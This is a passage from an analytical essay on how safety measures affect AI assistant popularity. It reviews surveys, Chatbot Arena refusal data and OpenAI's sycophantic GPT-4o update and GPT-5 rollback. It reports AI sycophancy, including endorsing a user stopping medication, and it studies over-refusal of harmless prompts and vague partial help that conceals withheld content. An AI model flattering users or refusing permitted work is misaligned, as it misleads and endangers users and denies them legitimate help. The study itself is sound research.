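According to Zou's summary, trust "is earned through use rather than reputation". The gap between an assistant's users and people who know of it but don't use it is 35 points for Claude and 24 for ChatGPT. Among people who know of ChatGPT but don't use it, 54% have it in their top three, which puts its users at about 78%. Each assistant's users therefore trust it about equally, and Claude's gap is larger mostly because its non-users trust it less than ChatGPT's non-users trust ChatGPT.

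A single survey cannot show whether using Claude made people trust it. People who already trusted a company are more likely to try its product, and those who were disappointed may have left, so the remaining users would trust it more even if using it changed nobody's mind. The ranking adds to the problem because people in Zou's survey used only about one and a half assistants on average, and it would be odd for them to leave one they use out of their top three. The 59% to 41% result compares the two products more directly, but people who know both well enough to rank them are an unusual group, and many may have added Claude because something about ChatGPT bothered them.

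Zou accepts this in the paper's conclusion and suggests a trial, or a survey that follows the same people over time. Researchers could model a trial on the Bing experiment by paying a random group of ChatGPT users to use Claude for a few weeks, then comparing their trust in it with that of a control group. Google users' opinion of Bing rose when they used it, and something similar may well happen with Claude. If use creates trust, free trials would win customers for a company that wants to sell a safer assistant, but if trust comes first, they would mainly attract people already inclined to switch.

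### Plans that are also less capable

Zou's plans did not differ in capability. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, came closer to measuring tolerance by studying advertisements. They asked Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and had 225 of them choose one of three:

- a free plan without advertisements, but with an older, limited model and restricted access at busy times;
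- a free plan with the latest model and advertisements at regular intervals;
- a $20 monthly plan with the latest model and no advertisements.

The plan with advertisements attracted 70%, the free plan with a weaker model 18% and the paid plan 12%. Of the 88% who did not choose the paid plan, about one in five accepted a weaker model to avoid advertisements. Another group could not choose the plan with advertisements, and 66% of them picked the weaker free plan and 34% the paid one. So for two-thirds of people, the paid plan's better model and other benefits were together worth less than $20 a month.

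In a second survey the researchers added a $10 plan with advertisements. The free plan with advertisements now attracted 30% and the plan with the weaker model 27%, so nearly half of those choosing between the two accepted the weaker model. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla attribute the change mainly to the larger number of options. But they had also changed the free plan, which now showed an advertisement after every search and gave no early access to new features, and they had people rate the plans instead of picking one. Heavier advertising could explain much of the shift, which would mean that tolerance for a weaker model depends on how unpleasant the alternative is.

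Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a survey of 833 Japanese adults who chose between assistants that varied separately in transparency, performance, cost and energy use. Transparency, meaning how clearly the assistant explained its decisions, had the largest effect on choices, even when it meant lower performance. But the size of each effect depends on the range of levels the survey offered. Going from no explanation to a full one may matter more to users than a small drop in performance, but less than a drop that makes the assistant useless. Estimating how much capability loss users will accept therefore requires knowing how much weight they give each unit of performance.

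In *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (2025), 957 women surveyed at a hospital in Hebei, China, chose between hypothetical health chatbots. The chatbots varied in accuracy, from 60% to 100%, and in whether they collected background information from the conversation. Whether a chatbot collected this information had no significant effect on the women's choices. They were willing to pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month for perfect accuracy, which is about 3.5 cents per percentage point if the comparison was with the least accurate chatbot.

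The weight of privacy is indistinguishable from zero, so the survey provides no evidence that the women would accept a less accurate chatbot in return for more privacy. But the survey is a weak test of demand for privacy, because the women were choosing only whether to allow the collection of questions and answers, which a health chatbot needs to work. Most of the women also could not have had much experience with chatbots when they answered, since ChatGPT had appeared only weeks before the survey began in December 2022.

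The dollar values from this survey and Zou's cannot be combined to estimate how much accuracy users would give up for privacy. Dividing the value of privacy by the value of a point of accuracy gives $11.20 / $0.035 = 320 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The groups surveyed were too different. Three-quarters of the women in Hebei lived in households with a monthly income of between 1,000 and 5,000 yuan per person, and they were valuing a health service at a time when chatbots were new. A usable estimate needs one set of people weighing privacy against accuracy.

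Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, designed an experiment that would measure how much accuracy students would give up for privacy. They registered it in May 2026 and plan to ask 2,310 students aged 18 to 25 in six European countries to make eight choices each between subscription plans that vary in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits and other features. Half the students will first read that basic AI skills make a job interview about 20% more likely. This could make them value accuracy more, so the other half will give the cleaner estimate. Benedetti and Blasco have not published any results.

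Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a larger experiment in which about 5,000 American adults each choose between AI assistants ten times. The assistants vary in price, access, provider and performance, which is shown as a score from 60 to 90 with a short description. One group can also choose an assistant from the US government. The experiment would show how many points of performance people would give up to use a provider they prefer, but not what they would give up for a particular privacy rule. Lee and Yang planned to finish collecting answers in April 2026 and have not published results either.

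Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about assistants for administrative work, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. They varied privacy and personalisation, which users partly lose when a company collects less data. Purpose affected demand most, but privacy and personalisation also mattered. Practical uses were the most popular and romance the least. Respondents thought other people were more interested in the unpopular uses than they said they were, which the researchers take as a sign that embarrassment makes people underreport their interest. Surveys usually overstate demand, but they may understate it for the most embarrassing uses, where people probably want privacy most.

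### What people would take to give up AI

The loss from having no AI assistant is an upper limit on any quality penalty. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this loss in March 2026 by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and no offers were paid out.

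The median user would accept $11.48 and the average user $124.50. In July 2025 the figures were $3.39 and $98. The median is far below the average because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% of people refused even $500. The researchers' curve for the share of users who turn down an offer can be written as:

share keeping their AI tools = 1 / (1 + (offer / 11.48)^0.41)

The exponent of 0.41 fits the published median and average. On this curve, 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, 56% for $20 and 71% for $100. The curve also predicts that 18% would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so the average of $124.50 may be too high. However, the researchers counted no value above $500, which lowers the average.

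How often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it. The median value for regular users was $36.90 higher than for infrequent ones. Users of several assistants did not value them significantly more than users of one, and values did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to substitute for one another. If so, a user whose assistant becomes more restrictive loses much less than these figures, because they can switch to a rival.

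Zou's $11.20 a month for keeping human reviewers out of conversations is closer to an average than a median, so it should be compared with the average value of AI assistants, $124.50. The median would make it hard to believe, because if half of users would give up every assistant for a month for $11.48, few of them would pay almost as much for this one protection. Since $11.20 is 9% of the average value, an average user would, very roughly, accept losing about a tenth of the value of AI in return for the promise. The share would be smaller for heavy users, because they have more to lose, unless they also value privacy more because they use AI for more sensitive tasks.

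## What users think of refusals

Refusals are the most visible loss that safety rules cause. Users experience them directly, whereas in a survey about subscription plans they have to imagine using a weaker product. Researchers can study how users react to real refusals because large collections of conversations and votes are public.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Many of these votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or a tie. According to Botnation's *Chatbot Arena*, the site was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

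The average model wins well under half of its comparisons. Each comparison produces either one win and one loss or two ties, so:

average win rate = (1 − share of ties) / 2

With ties in about 31% of comparisons, the average is about 34.5%. A win rate of 36% is therefore slightly better than average.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The categories include ethical refusals, in which the model declines for reasons such as safety or law; technical refusals, in which it lacks the information or ability to answer; and answers that come with a warning. The classifier correctly categorised 88% of the labelled answers held back to test it.

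| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals tied unusually often, probably because the other model frequently refused the same prompt. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, the refusal won only one time in 25. After accounting for which models were competing, how the other model replied and how long the answers were, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points. The raw gap was smaller, at 28 points, because a model usually wins when it answers a prompt that the other model refuses.

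Answers with an ethical warning did far better than refusals, so people seem to mind not getting an answer more than reading a warning. Pasch suggests that technical refusals lose less often than ethical ones because people accept a system's limits more readily than its judgement of their request. The quality of the competing answer may also matter. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model has live data, an ordinary answer is probably a guess, and some voters will prefer a refusal that explains the data is unavailable.

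### Sensitive prompts and better wording

Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was risky. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as hate speech, violence and requests for help with crime. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. They won 15% of the time on requests for help with illegal activity, but only 5% on violent or sexual content. Part of the difference may arise because the rival model was probably also more likely to refuse flagged prompts.

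Of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, 70% had not been flagged by the filter. Many of these were jokes, hypothetical questions or requests for help with cheating in video games. Most of the penalty in Pasch's data therefore came from requests that a company could probably have answered with little risk.

Longer refusals also did better. Increasing an ethical refusal's length by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. But the same increase raised the chance by about 8 points across all answers, so voters may just like longer text. Matching the wording of the user's prompt more closely added only 1.6 points.

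### Partial help

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested different ways of refusing in an experiment with 480 Americans. Each participant put eight questions to chatbots and rated the prewritten replies, giving 3,840 ratings in total. The questions were neutral, such as how to prevent network intrusions, but the researchers gave each one an innocent or a harmful motive. For example, a participant might play an IT specialist protecting a company or a hacker trying to get past its defences. Half the participants received full answers to their innocent requests and some form of refusal to their harmful ones, while the other half received the reverse.

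| Reply | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | Frustration (1 to 7) | Willingness to use the chatbot again (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial help | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Partial help meant general information about the topic with nothing specific enough to act on. It lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, whereas a flat refusal lowered it by 3.5 points. Partial help also lowered scores on the other six measures, including helpfulness and ethical appropriateness, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

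The motive people were assigned explained about 2% of the variation in how helpful they found a reply and almost none of the variation in their satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues also report that people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals, but their analysis can't establish this because it included the motive, the type of reply and whether the reply suited the motive, and the first two determine the third. Adding up the estimated effects for each situation avoids this problem. Satisfaction with partial help is then the same for both motives, and satisfaction with a flat refusal is about 0.7 points higher when the motive is harmful.

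The participants were playing a role, and because the questions were neutral, even the full answers contained nothing dangerous. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react when a safeguard blocks a harmless question than of how they would react if it blocked a dangerous one.

Partial help also has an honesty problem, because the replies in the experiment were deliberately vague and didn't admit to leaving anything out. A company with a strict honesty rule would have to say what it was withholding. Users might like those replies less, but the experiment didn't test this. Another compromise is to pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5.

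The models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave partial help, possibly because reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it below other kinds of refusal. Newer models seem to do better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 39% of refusals included a safer alternative. A decline in apologies could offset this improvement. More than 90% of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models included an apology in early 2024, but at most 4% did by early 2026. About 70% of all refusals in the study gave ethical reasons. Li and colleagues did not measure how users reacted.

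### What a rare refusal costs

A large penalty per refusal can still have a small effect on how people rate a model overall:

average loss = share of prompts refused × loss per refusal

If a model refuses 1% of prompts and each refusal lowers its win rate on that prompt by 28 points, its average win rate falls by 0.28 points, from 36% to about 35.7%. With Pasch's estimate of 37 points per refusal, the fall is still only 0.37 points. Ethical refusals made up 2.66% of the answers in his data, which implies an average loss of about 0.7 points at 28 points per refusal.

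The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives a rough check on this arithmetic. Each participant rated 18 answers, and some participants received two refusals with a short explanation among the 18. The refusals were rated 1.91 out of 5 on average, while participants who saw no refusals rated their answers 3.38. The formula predicts that the refusals would lower the average rating by 2/18 × (3.38 − 1.91) = 0.16 points. The actual loss was also about 0.16, so the refusals did not make people less satisfied with the other answers.

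Participants' overall rating of the AI system did not fall detectably either, even when it refused four questions out of 18. However, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the systems that refused lower, by 0.4 points. The explanations made refusals more acceptable when the system refused two questions but had no clear effect when it refused four. The refusals were worded as an inability to answer, so they resemble Pasch's technical refusals more than his ethical ones. Ethical refusals might damage a system's reputation more.

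An average also doesn't show which users get the refusals. Suppose a model refuses 1% of all prompts, and all of those prompts come from 5% of its users. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, the model refuses a fifth of what those users ask. Its win rate among them falls by 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points, while the other 95% see no change. A company that looked only at the average would see a loss of 0.28 points and might miss that it was about to lose the biologists or security researchers who use its model.

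Refusal rates measured in 2026 vary widely with the type of prompt. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, with no refusals in English or German but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

Refusals are a bigger problem for harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of this kind. On the harder OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts, and a separate safety classifier blocked another 17.4%. Someone whose ordinary work resembled that test would have 23.6% of their requests refused or blocked. At 28 points per refusal, that would lower the model's win rate by 6.6 points. The classifier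 would cause nearly three-quarters of that loss, so training the model to refuse less would recover only a small part of it.

### From a lost vote to a lost user

Pasch's comparisons involve models that are several generations old, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots are not typical users. Some of them probably write prompts to find out what a model will refuse. Voters also see the other model's answer beside the refusal, while someone using a single assistant sees only the refusal and may assume that other assistants would refuse too.

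Voting also takes little effort and doesn't commit the voter to anything. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people sent another message after a refusal, which is closer to measuring whether they leave. He used public logs of conversations with 15 models. Because a model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another, whether a particular user got a refusal was partly a matter of chance, much as in an experiment. For example, people sent GPT-4 Turbo an identically worded request for a cartoon episode ten times, and it refused nine times and complied once.

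Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and conversation set. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Comparing refused and answered prompts without adjusting for their differences often exaggerated the damage. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after he adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue the conversation, whatever reply they get.

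The effect also depended on who was using the model. A refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample of only riskier prompts. People who often send such prompts may be more used to refusals or more determined to get an answer. After refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated the request or pushed harder for it, so users who continue the conversation are not necessarily content with the refusal.

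Kireyev's logs also come largely from enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Someone who ends a conversation may return the next day, or may take that one request to a rival and keep using the original assistant for everything else. Kireyev's method can't detect people who come back less often or not at all, and such people accounted for most of Pandora's losses.

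Votes and message counts also leave out the people a refusal protects. In Pasch's study, ethical refusals of requests for help with illegal activity lost 34% of the time and won 15%, but the people an answer might have harmed had no vote.

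## Flattering and candid answers in ChatGPT and in experiments

An assistant that answers every request can still displease people by telling them they are wrong. Many users like *sycophancy*, in which an assistant tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A rule against sycophancy doesn't necessarily lower a model's test scores, and may raise them, but users can still feel that the product has got worse. OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in spring 2025 and less flattering that summer, and users' reactions give a rough idea of how much they mind losing the flattery.

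### How a more flattering GPT-4o won its tests

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, partly on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT showed people such pairs millions of times a day. Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposts a Wall Street Journal article in which people who worked on the model describe the effect. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices scored little better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on Chatbot Arena. The training also increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump, but the article doesn't give the size of the increase.

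*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company prepared an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions and gave the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test, which compares the behavior of people who get different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

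The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account. The company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. A few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users and released it.

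### Four days in April

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Many users soon posted examples of its flattery on social media. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more alarming case, listed in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about a day.

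The complaints show that some people found the flattery repellent, but they don't show how many did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the company has published no figures showing that people used ChatGPT less that weekend. Four days would be too short to measure a gradual loss of users. Most people who received HH may have liked it as much as the test group had.

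The version that OpenAI brought back, known as GG, was also flattering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Users had loudly rejected the more flattering model, but they went on using GG, which was somewhat less flattering, for months. The harm from flattery fell on a small number of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

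### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, an American child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The same month, OpenAI announced that changes to GPT-5 had caused a 65% drop in the rate of answers that did not fully follow its mental health guidance.

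Some users called the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who could read it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

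This is the most direct evidence that a safety change made a leading chatbot less popular, but it is limited. OpenAI has not published the message, so the evidence comes from employees' accounts. The 5% is a growth target and does not measure how many users the company had lost. Turley may have based his judgement on internal data, but he may also have been offering the most obvious explanation for a disappointing autumn.

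Other things changed in the same weeks. Google released an image generator, Nano Banana, shortly after GPT-5, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer. Some people may have moved to Gemini because GPT-5 was cold, and others to make pictures. GPT-5 also had different strengths from the old model, which OpenAI withdrew at the same time. To isolate the effect of tone, OpenAI would have had to give a random group of users the new model with the old manner.

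Platformer nevertheless states flatly that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement. It does not explain how it knows this, and it discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The claim is plausible because if training on users' preferences produced a "wow" increase in daily use, relying less on those preferences would probably reverse part of that increase.

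ChatGPT kept growing overall. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, put its record at 910 million. The new tone slowed ChatGPT's growth but did not cause users to leave en masse.

In December Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review so that ChatGPT can be warm without becoming overly agreeable.

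### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers days after launching GPT-5. Some of them needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth, according to OpenAI (2026). On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

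Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000. Some of these users protested loudly, and others built their own copies through OpenAI's service for software developers, where GPT-4o was still available.

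The 0.1% share of users who chose GPT-4o understates how many were attached to it, because the total includes free users, who could not choose the model. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o instead of the default, and some who preferred it probably never did.

By then OpenAI had also made the newer models warmer. It says GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a tone such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. The 0.1% were therefore the people who were not satisfied even with a warmer replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how many had disliked GPT-5 in August.

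In early February, shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder. Growth that fast could easily hide the loss of 100,000 users, or several times that many, from the retirement.

### Experiments with flattering and candid assistants

OpenAI's changes coincided with too many others to show the effect of flattery alone. Researchers can vary flattery while keeping the underlying model the same.

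*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, where commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that sided with either the writer or the commenters. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of the user's behavior.

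In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, depending on the measure, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model also rated their own behavior as 25% more right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

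The second experiment probably exaggerates how much lower users rate candid answers. The researchers told the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were, even though an honest adviser would agree with some users. However, the gap in quality ratings was the same in the first experiment, where the critical answer at least matched what most people thought.

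Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which questioned the user's views. They had 500 Americans describe a personal problem and talk briefly to each assistant without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. Based on the published test statistic, the other two received about 25% and 20%, but it is unclear which received more.

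People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Both groups cited useful advice as their reason about equally often, so the sycophantic assistant's advantage was that it was more pleasant to talk to.

In another experiment by the same researchers, 1,364 participants either held twelve conversations over three weeks with one of the three assistants or were in a control group without one. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew over time. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. By the end, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

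About 16% of the people with an assistant did not complete all twelve conversations, with no detectable difference between the assistants. This is the closest measure in these studies of people leaving, and it gives no evidence that candour drove them away. However, participants were offered a $10 bonus for finishing and had no competing assistant to switch to.

### What an objective assistant loses

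Both sets of experiments concern personal advice, where people may especially want sympathy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instead tested assistants on policy debates and emails. They told an objective version of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. They told a second version to be mildly agreeable and a third to be strongly agreeable, and gave a fourth no special instructions.

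The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed in a test where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
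|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version less than the one without instructions, by 0.52 points, but exchanged about as many messages with it. They became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions. Losing confidence is a benefit if the confidence was unjustified, though people may not see it that way.

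In the writing study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People added more text after feedback from the objective version than from the mildly agreeable one. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so franker criticism did not detectably improve the results on this fairly easy task.

These results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The participants never saw the accuracy test, and an opinion about a four-day week has no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have given it lower ratings because of its tone. They cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted in AI. As with privacy, what people say they want in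 general poorly predicts how they rate a product that provides it.

### Answers that admit uncertainty

A candid assistant must sometimes admit that it does not know. One objection is that users, who are used to getting an answer to almost anything, would abandon an assistant that did this often. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues only partly supports this, because people disliked the refusals but did not rate the system as a whole detectably lower. The experiment did not test an assistant that declined half of what people asked.

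The newer of the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA declined to answer 52% of the questions, but those questions are much harder than most requests, as the older model's 75% error rate suggests. If one request in twenty were that hard, and the assistant declined 52% of those and answered all the others, it would decline 2.6% of all requests. Based on the ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, this would lower the average rating by about 0.04 points out of 5. A person who uses an assistant mainly to look up obscure facts would have far more requests declined.

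Whether a user is better off with the model that declines depends on what errors cost. Count a right answer as worth 1, a wrong answer as costing c, and an "I don't know" as costing a in annoyance. For 100 SimpleQA questions, the two models are worth:

newer model: 22 − 26c − 52a

older model: 24 − 75c − a

If c is the harm from a wrong answer and a is the harm from an admission of ignorance, the newer model is better when 49c is more than 2 + 51a, or roughly when c is greater than 0.04 + a. The user should prefer the model that declines as soon as a wrong answer does slightly more harm than an admission of ignorance. A wrong answer about a medical dose or a legal deadline does far more harm, though one in a pub quiz may do none.

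Users feel the two costs at different times, which creates a difficulty for an honest company. They feel the annoyance immediately, but they discover an error later or never, and may not connect it with the assistant. A short test therefore counts nearly all of a and little of c, which biases it against candour. A longer test would give people time to learn which assistant misleads them, though Pandora's listeners needed more than a year to settle into a new habit. In a statement about the April update, quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

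An honest company can avoid some of this annoyance by letting the model give hedged answers, as Yona, Geva and Matias propose, or by making the model more accurate. Platformer reports that OpenAI measured GPT-5.2 as 38% less prone to making up facts than its predecessor. OpenAI also said that the model wrongly refused fewer requests. In Altman's question-and-answer sessions, refusals seemed to upset users more than safety did. A more capable model can therefore reduce c without raising a, but a company that can't improve its model has to trade one against the other.

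### When flattery stops working

People preferred HH in OpenAI's test but mocked it after its release. One explanation is that flattery works only while people take it for an honest opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. After the April update, a reporter for Fortune (2025) felt good when ChatGPT called the reporter's ideas "amazing" and "a game-changer", but then began to wonder whether it would ever call an idea second-rate.

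People can rarely recognize flattery from a single answer, since the idea it praises might really be good. The pattern becomes clear over many answers, or when other people post theirs. Someone who compares two answers to one question, as in OpenAI's preference tests, sees the praise but can't tell that it is habitual. The A/B test lasted longer, but it involved a small group of users, and there was no public outcry to alert them. Once thousands of people were sharing absurd examples, users had a reason to reread the praise they had received.

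More flattery also seems to stop making a model more appealing past some point. In Naveed and Fain's study, the version without special instructions already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, and making it more agreeable did not improve its ratings. A company that starts from a model like that has little to gain from more flattery and can lose its reputation, but it can lose users by removing the flattery. This fits OpenAI's trouble with both HH and GPT-5. The study did not find that people disliked the strongly agreeable version, perhaps because three short discussions gave them too little time to tire of it.

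The test users and the critics may also have been different people. Users could have preferred HH on average even if a minority hated it, and OpenAI would have learned about that minority from complaints. In that case, no one would have had to change their mind. OpenAI's published information can't rule this out, and the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

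In the choice among three assistants, 45% of people picked one of the two that did not flatter them. Under the logit model, either of those two alone against the flatterer would have been chosen 27% to 31% of the time. The real share would probably have been higher, because many people who preferred the missing candid assistant would have switched to the other one. Demand for candour is therefore sizeable even in personal advice, and it may be larger for work, where flattering a bad plan costs money. ChatGPT users can now choose a "candid" personality. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such options are enough, because most people chose the flatterer even after trying the alternatives, and the people whom flattery harms may be among them.

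A friendlier tone may also reduce the appeal of flattery. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote each answer in the voice of a close friend, without changing what it said. Flattery raised people's intention to use the model again by about 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the tone was machine-like, and by an estimated 0.26 points when it was friendly. This 0.57-point reduction was only just statistically significant, so its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than the whole advantage. If the effect holds up, much of what people missed in GPT-5 was warmth, which an assistant can offer while still telling them they are wrong.

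## Claude Fable 5 and its broad safeguards

The quality penalty of a safety rule is easier to see in Claude Fable 5 than in GPT-5, because Anthropic released the same model in two versions on June 9, 2026, and the penalty is the difference between them. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general sale with all its safeguards.

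### What the classifiers blocked

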